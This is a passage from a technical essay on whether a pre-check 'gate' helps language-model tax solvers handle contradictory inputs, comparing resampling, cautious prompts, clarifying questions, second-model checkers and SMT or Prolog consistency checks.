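For GPT-5 mini, B is 76.0 points and C is 5.1, so the gate pays if more than about 6% of inputs are contradictory. The threshold is about 5% for Kimi K2.5 and 0.6% for Qwen3.7-Plus, where B is 63.0 and C is 0.4. (All the break-even figures here are arithmetic on published rates, not results from the tax study.)

If a service handles 1,000 files and 20 contain a contradiction, GPT-5 mini's gate would stop about 15 unsupported figures and withhold about 50 correct ones. If withholding a correct figure is as harmful as releasing an unsupported one, the gate would do more harm than good.

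The formula gives a threshold of zero for Gemini 2.5 Flash because its check flagged none of the 91 sound cases. With a sample that small, the true false-flag rate could still be about 3%, which would put the threshold near 4%.

Equal losses are also unlikely. Let r be the harm avoided by withholding an answer to a contradictory case, divided by the harm of withholding a correct answer to a sound one. The threshold then becomes C / (C + rB):

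| r | GPT-5 mini | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.7-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11.8% | 8.8% | 1.3% |
| 1 | 6.3% | 4.6% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 0.7% | 0.5% | 0.06% |

A ratio of 0.5 is plausible. If Alice's two filing sentences are equally likely to be the mistake, $6,621 is the right answer half the time, and stopping it does half as much good. But if withholding an answer only leads to a phone call, r could be well above 10.

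Jurayj and colleagues put dollar figures on these losses. Each refusal costs $270, the amount an average American spends on filing. An overstated tax costs the full overpayment. An understated tax costs a 20% penalty, but only if the shortfall exceeds $5,000 or 10% of the tax due, whichever is larger.

If Alice really filed jointly, the $6,621 answer makes her overpay by $2,239. If the two sentences are equally likely to be true, the expected loss is about $1,120, so withholding the answer saves about $850 after subtracting the $270 cost of withholding it. Withholding a correct answer to a sound case also costs $270, so r is about 3.1, and the threshold for GPT-5 mini falls to about 2% if every contradiction resembles Alice's. But a solver that returned the joint figure of $4,382 would be charged nothing under this scheme, because the shortfall would be well under $5,000 even if she had filed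 separately. Withholding that answer would therefore cost $270 without preventing any loss.

Better solvers make the gate less useful. Suppose a newer model already abstained on 70% of contradictory cases, and the gate raised this to 80% while still lowering accuracy on clean inputs by 5.1 points. If errors on contradictory and clean inputs were equally harmful, the gate would be worthwhile only when more than a third of inputs were contradictory. The newest models in Yang and Wang's engineering study rejected every impossible mechanics problem unprompted, so a service that upgrades its solver should measure B and C again.

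### Running the solver again

To test whether any extra call would help, regardless of its prompt, Sadowski and Chudziak compared each accurate model's three solving runs and treated any disagreement as a reason to abstain. This flagged only 11% to 35% of the contradictory inputs, compared with 75% to 83% for the check. It also flagged 3% to 14% of the sound inputs and needs two extra calls instead of one.

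Checking whether two runs agree filters out ordinary mistakes fairly well. On the original SARA cases, Jurayj and colleagues got 76 exactly correct answers and 24 wrong ones from GPT-5 in a single run. When they accepted an answer only if two runs agreed, they got 73 correct answers, 9 wrong ones and 18 refusals. An arithmetic slip often comes out differently the second time, but a model that habitually follows one filing sentence and ignores the other may do so in both runs, in which case comparing the answers won't catch the error.

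The comparison puts resampling at a slight disadvantage, because four of the six models ran at temperature 0, where runs differ only through small irregularities in the computation. Sadowski and Chudziak didn't try a higher temperature, which would produce more varied answers. But variation helps only if the model sometimes uses one fact and sometimes the other. If it follows the separate-filing sentence 90% of the time, three independent runs will disagree on the filing status in only 27% of cases. Even if it follows each sentence half the time, all three runs will agree in a quarter of cases.

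### Cautious prompts and clarifying questions

A developer could avoid the second call by changing the solver's instructions. Yan and colleagues tried three such changes on their pictures with hidden problems. The first was a system prompt, a standing instruction before the user's request, that told the model to be cautious and to question the request if necessary. The second allowed the model to ask a clarifying question instead of answering. The third required it to ask one. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model dealt with the hidden problem, either in its answer or by asking a relevant question.

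| Prompt | o3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 31.5 | 35.4 |
| Cautious system prompt | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Question permitted | 32.8 | 58.2 |
| Question required | 94.6 | 96.3 |

The cautious prompt helped less with contradictions than with the set as a whole. On web pages with conflicting facts, it raised the scores of o3 and GPT-4o by 12 points each, to about 37% and 44%. Two of the four open models did slightly worse on these pages.

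Allowing o3 to ask questions hardly helped. It asked in only 13.8% of cases, although 99% of its questions were relevant. GPT-4o asked about half the time, which explains most of its larger gain.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, but newer models also ask too few questions. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-27B asked a question on at most 2% of deliberately vague requests when it wasn't prompted to ask. Two human readers each chose to ask on at least 96% of a sample of these requests. The readers saw the complete version of each request beside the vague one, which must have made the gaps easier to see, but that can't account for such a large difference. In *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026), nearly all the models asked fewer questions than the programming tasks required, and letting them reason first did not make them ask more. Both tests concern vagueness, and a contradiction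 like Alice's may be easier or harder to ask about.

Requiring the model to ask a question produced the best scores in the table, but the evidence for it is the weakest. Yan and colleagues tested the prompt only on pictures that came with a real problem, so there was always something relevant to ask. Given Alice's original file, a model that must ask something might ask whether she is blind, which is the kind of detail the tax check already flags.

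A fair test has to include sound inputs and judge the content of the model's questions. *When and What to Ask* (2026) measures how often a model asks about vague tasks and how often it answers clear ones directly. A model forced to ask every time would score 100% on the first measure and zero on the second, no matter how well it found faults. The paper also counts needless questions, which would be more informative here.

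Questions may affect the reader too. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), people reported the error in 38% of faulty replies when the model had asked nothing beforehand, and in 30% when it had asked a clarifying question. The difference is modest for 180 replies in each group, but someone who has just answered a sensible question about Alice's filing status might well check the resulting figure less carefully.

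### A label in the same reply

Another option is to have the model classify the input before it answers. Madiraju told Gemma 4 E2B, the smallest model in the usable-premise tests, to label each question ANSWER, ASK or REJECT and then respond. Its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 60.8% to 39.2%, and the share of contradictory questions it correctly rejected fell from 30% to 5%.

This tested only one prompt on one very small model. Other designs that put a verdict and an answer in one reply have done better, including DeIllusionLLM and the engineering study's status field with a "flawed" option, though that field also seemed to make the model solve fewer sound problems correctly. The gate can withhold an answer, but it can't make the solver's answers worse, because it leaves the solver's prompt unchanged.

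A premise-checking prompt on its own had set off many false alarms, so Wagner ran a probe on the model's activations and added the prompt only when the probe suggested a false premise. This tripled the share of the model's objections that were justified. A tax service that uses a model through a company's API, as Sadowski and Chudziak did, usually can't read the activations, so this method is mostly available to people who run open models themselves.

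### Should a different model do the check?

The gate uses the same model to check the input and to solve the problem, so a contradiction that the model can't recognise will get past both calls. With GPT-5 mini, about 23% of the contradictory inputs got past both. Sadowski and Chudziak used one model to test whether it could detect what it had ignored when solving. People running a service have no reason to limit themselves to one model.

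There is good evidence that models tend to miss their own errors when they check answers. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six open models judge wrong answers to questions about medical images, without telling them which model had written each answer. All six accepted their own wrong answers more readily than the other models' wrong answers, with odds ratios from 2.3 to 8.5. At those ratios, a model that accepted half of the other models' errors would accept 70% to 90% of comparable errors of its own.

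Hiding the wrong answer wasn't enough to fix this. When the models solved the questions again without access to it, they made the same or a compatible error 79% of the time. This result is relevant to the tax gate because its check also runs without the solver's answer. But the tax check has the advantage of giving the model a different task, whereas the medical models solved the same problem twice.

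A narrower question did help. Jin and colleagues had the model identify a visible detail that would distinguish the proposed answer from a rival, then look for that detail without knowing which answer the detail would support. This caught 24% of the wrongly accepted answers and overturned 12% of the rightly accepted ones. A comparable tax check, which would need its own test, might list every statement about Alice's filing status and then compare them, instead of asking whether the whole file is consistent.

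*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared reviewers from different companies. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. Two separate reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors between them, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%.

Much of the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer. Two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a lighter model, was no better than the original model reviewing its own work. Song acknowledges that the records of the same-model reviews can't be checked against raw output, and that an unaudited program identified which errors each review had found.

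For tax, the published rates are enough to estimate how well one model would work with another as its checker. The check doesn't use the solver's answer, so its results don't depend on which model solves the case. If GPT-5 mini solved the cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash checked them, the pair would abstain on at least 79.9% of the contradictory inputs and keep GPT-5 mini's clean accuracy of 96.7%. When GPT-5 mini does both, it abstains on 77.2% and its clean accuracy drops to 91.6%. Choosing Gemini after seeing its results makes the estimate somewhat optimistic, but a service could choose a checker the same way using a sample of its own files.

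A system could also run both checks and withhold the answer if either reported a contradiction. This would catch at least as many contradictions as the better check alone, but it could also raise more false flags. The averages don't show how often the two models miss the same cases. Sadowski and Chudziak have released their results, so someone could check this case by case.

### Checking the facts with logic

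A formal checker doesn't rely on a language model to notice the conflict. The usual tool is an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any possible situation would make a set of logical statements all true. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) gives the two verdicts as SAT, if such a situation exists, and UNSAT, if none does. Alice's case needs three statements:

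- Alice and Bob filed jointly in 2017.
- Alice and Bob filed separately in 2017.
- No couple files both jointly and separately in the same year.

The solver will return UNSAT every time. Many solvers can also return an "unsat core", a subset of the statements that can't all be true. When a solver can't, *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (2026) approximates one by removing statements one at a time until the conflict disappears. The clerk would then know which sentences to ask Alice about.

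But in practice, a language model usually has to translate the file into logic. It might write down only one of the filing statements, as the solver in effect does, and the logic would then be consistent. It might also add a conflict of its own. In an example from *Sequent-Prover* (2026), a model reached a wrong answer after assuming that rabbits, squirrels and turtles were separate categories, which was not in the premises. A small model trained to use the Z3 solver got UNSAT for both a claim and its negation. It then tested the premises without the claim, found them inconsistent too, and traced the inconsistency to the added assumption.

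In *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency*, Yadamsuren, Platt and Diaz (2025) ran into the first problem with a real tax law. Section 121 of the Internal Revenue Code lets people exclude some of the profit from selling a home. For certain couples, the words "whichever is applicable" can be read two ways, which in one example give limits of $500,000 and $375,000. (A later regulation settled the matter.) GPT-4o found this conflict with only one of three prompts, the one that quoted the ambiguous phrase.

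A Prolog version of the section found the conflict reliably only after several corrections. The earlier code, which GPT-4o helped write, contained only one of the two readings, so it had no conflict to find. GPT-5 found the missing reading by comparing the code with a legal scholar's earlier formal version. This conflict is in the statute, but a translator could drop one of Alice's filing sentences in the same way.

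The choice of logic program also matters. Jurayj and colleagues had models turn tax cases into Prolog and counted a program that failed to run as a refusal. Ordinary Prolog doesn't flag two conflicting facts unless someone writes a rule that makes them conflict, so a program containing both filing statuses might run without an error and return a tax bill. They tested only sound cases, so their refusal rates don't show how often this would happen.

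Formal rules could help most with dependents, where the models' own checks did worst. If the rules spelled out the legal tests for a dependent, a file in which Alice has a child but no dependents would be SAT. It would be UNSAT only if it also showed that the child met those tests.
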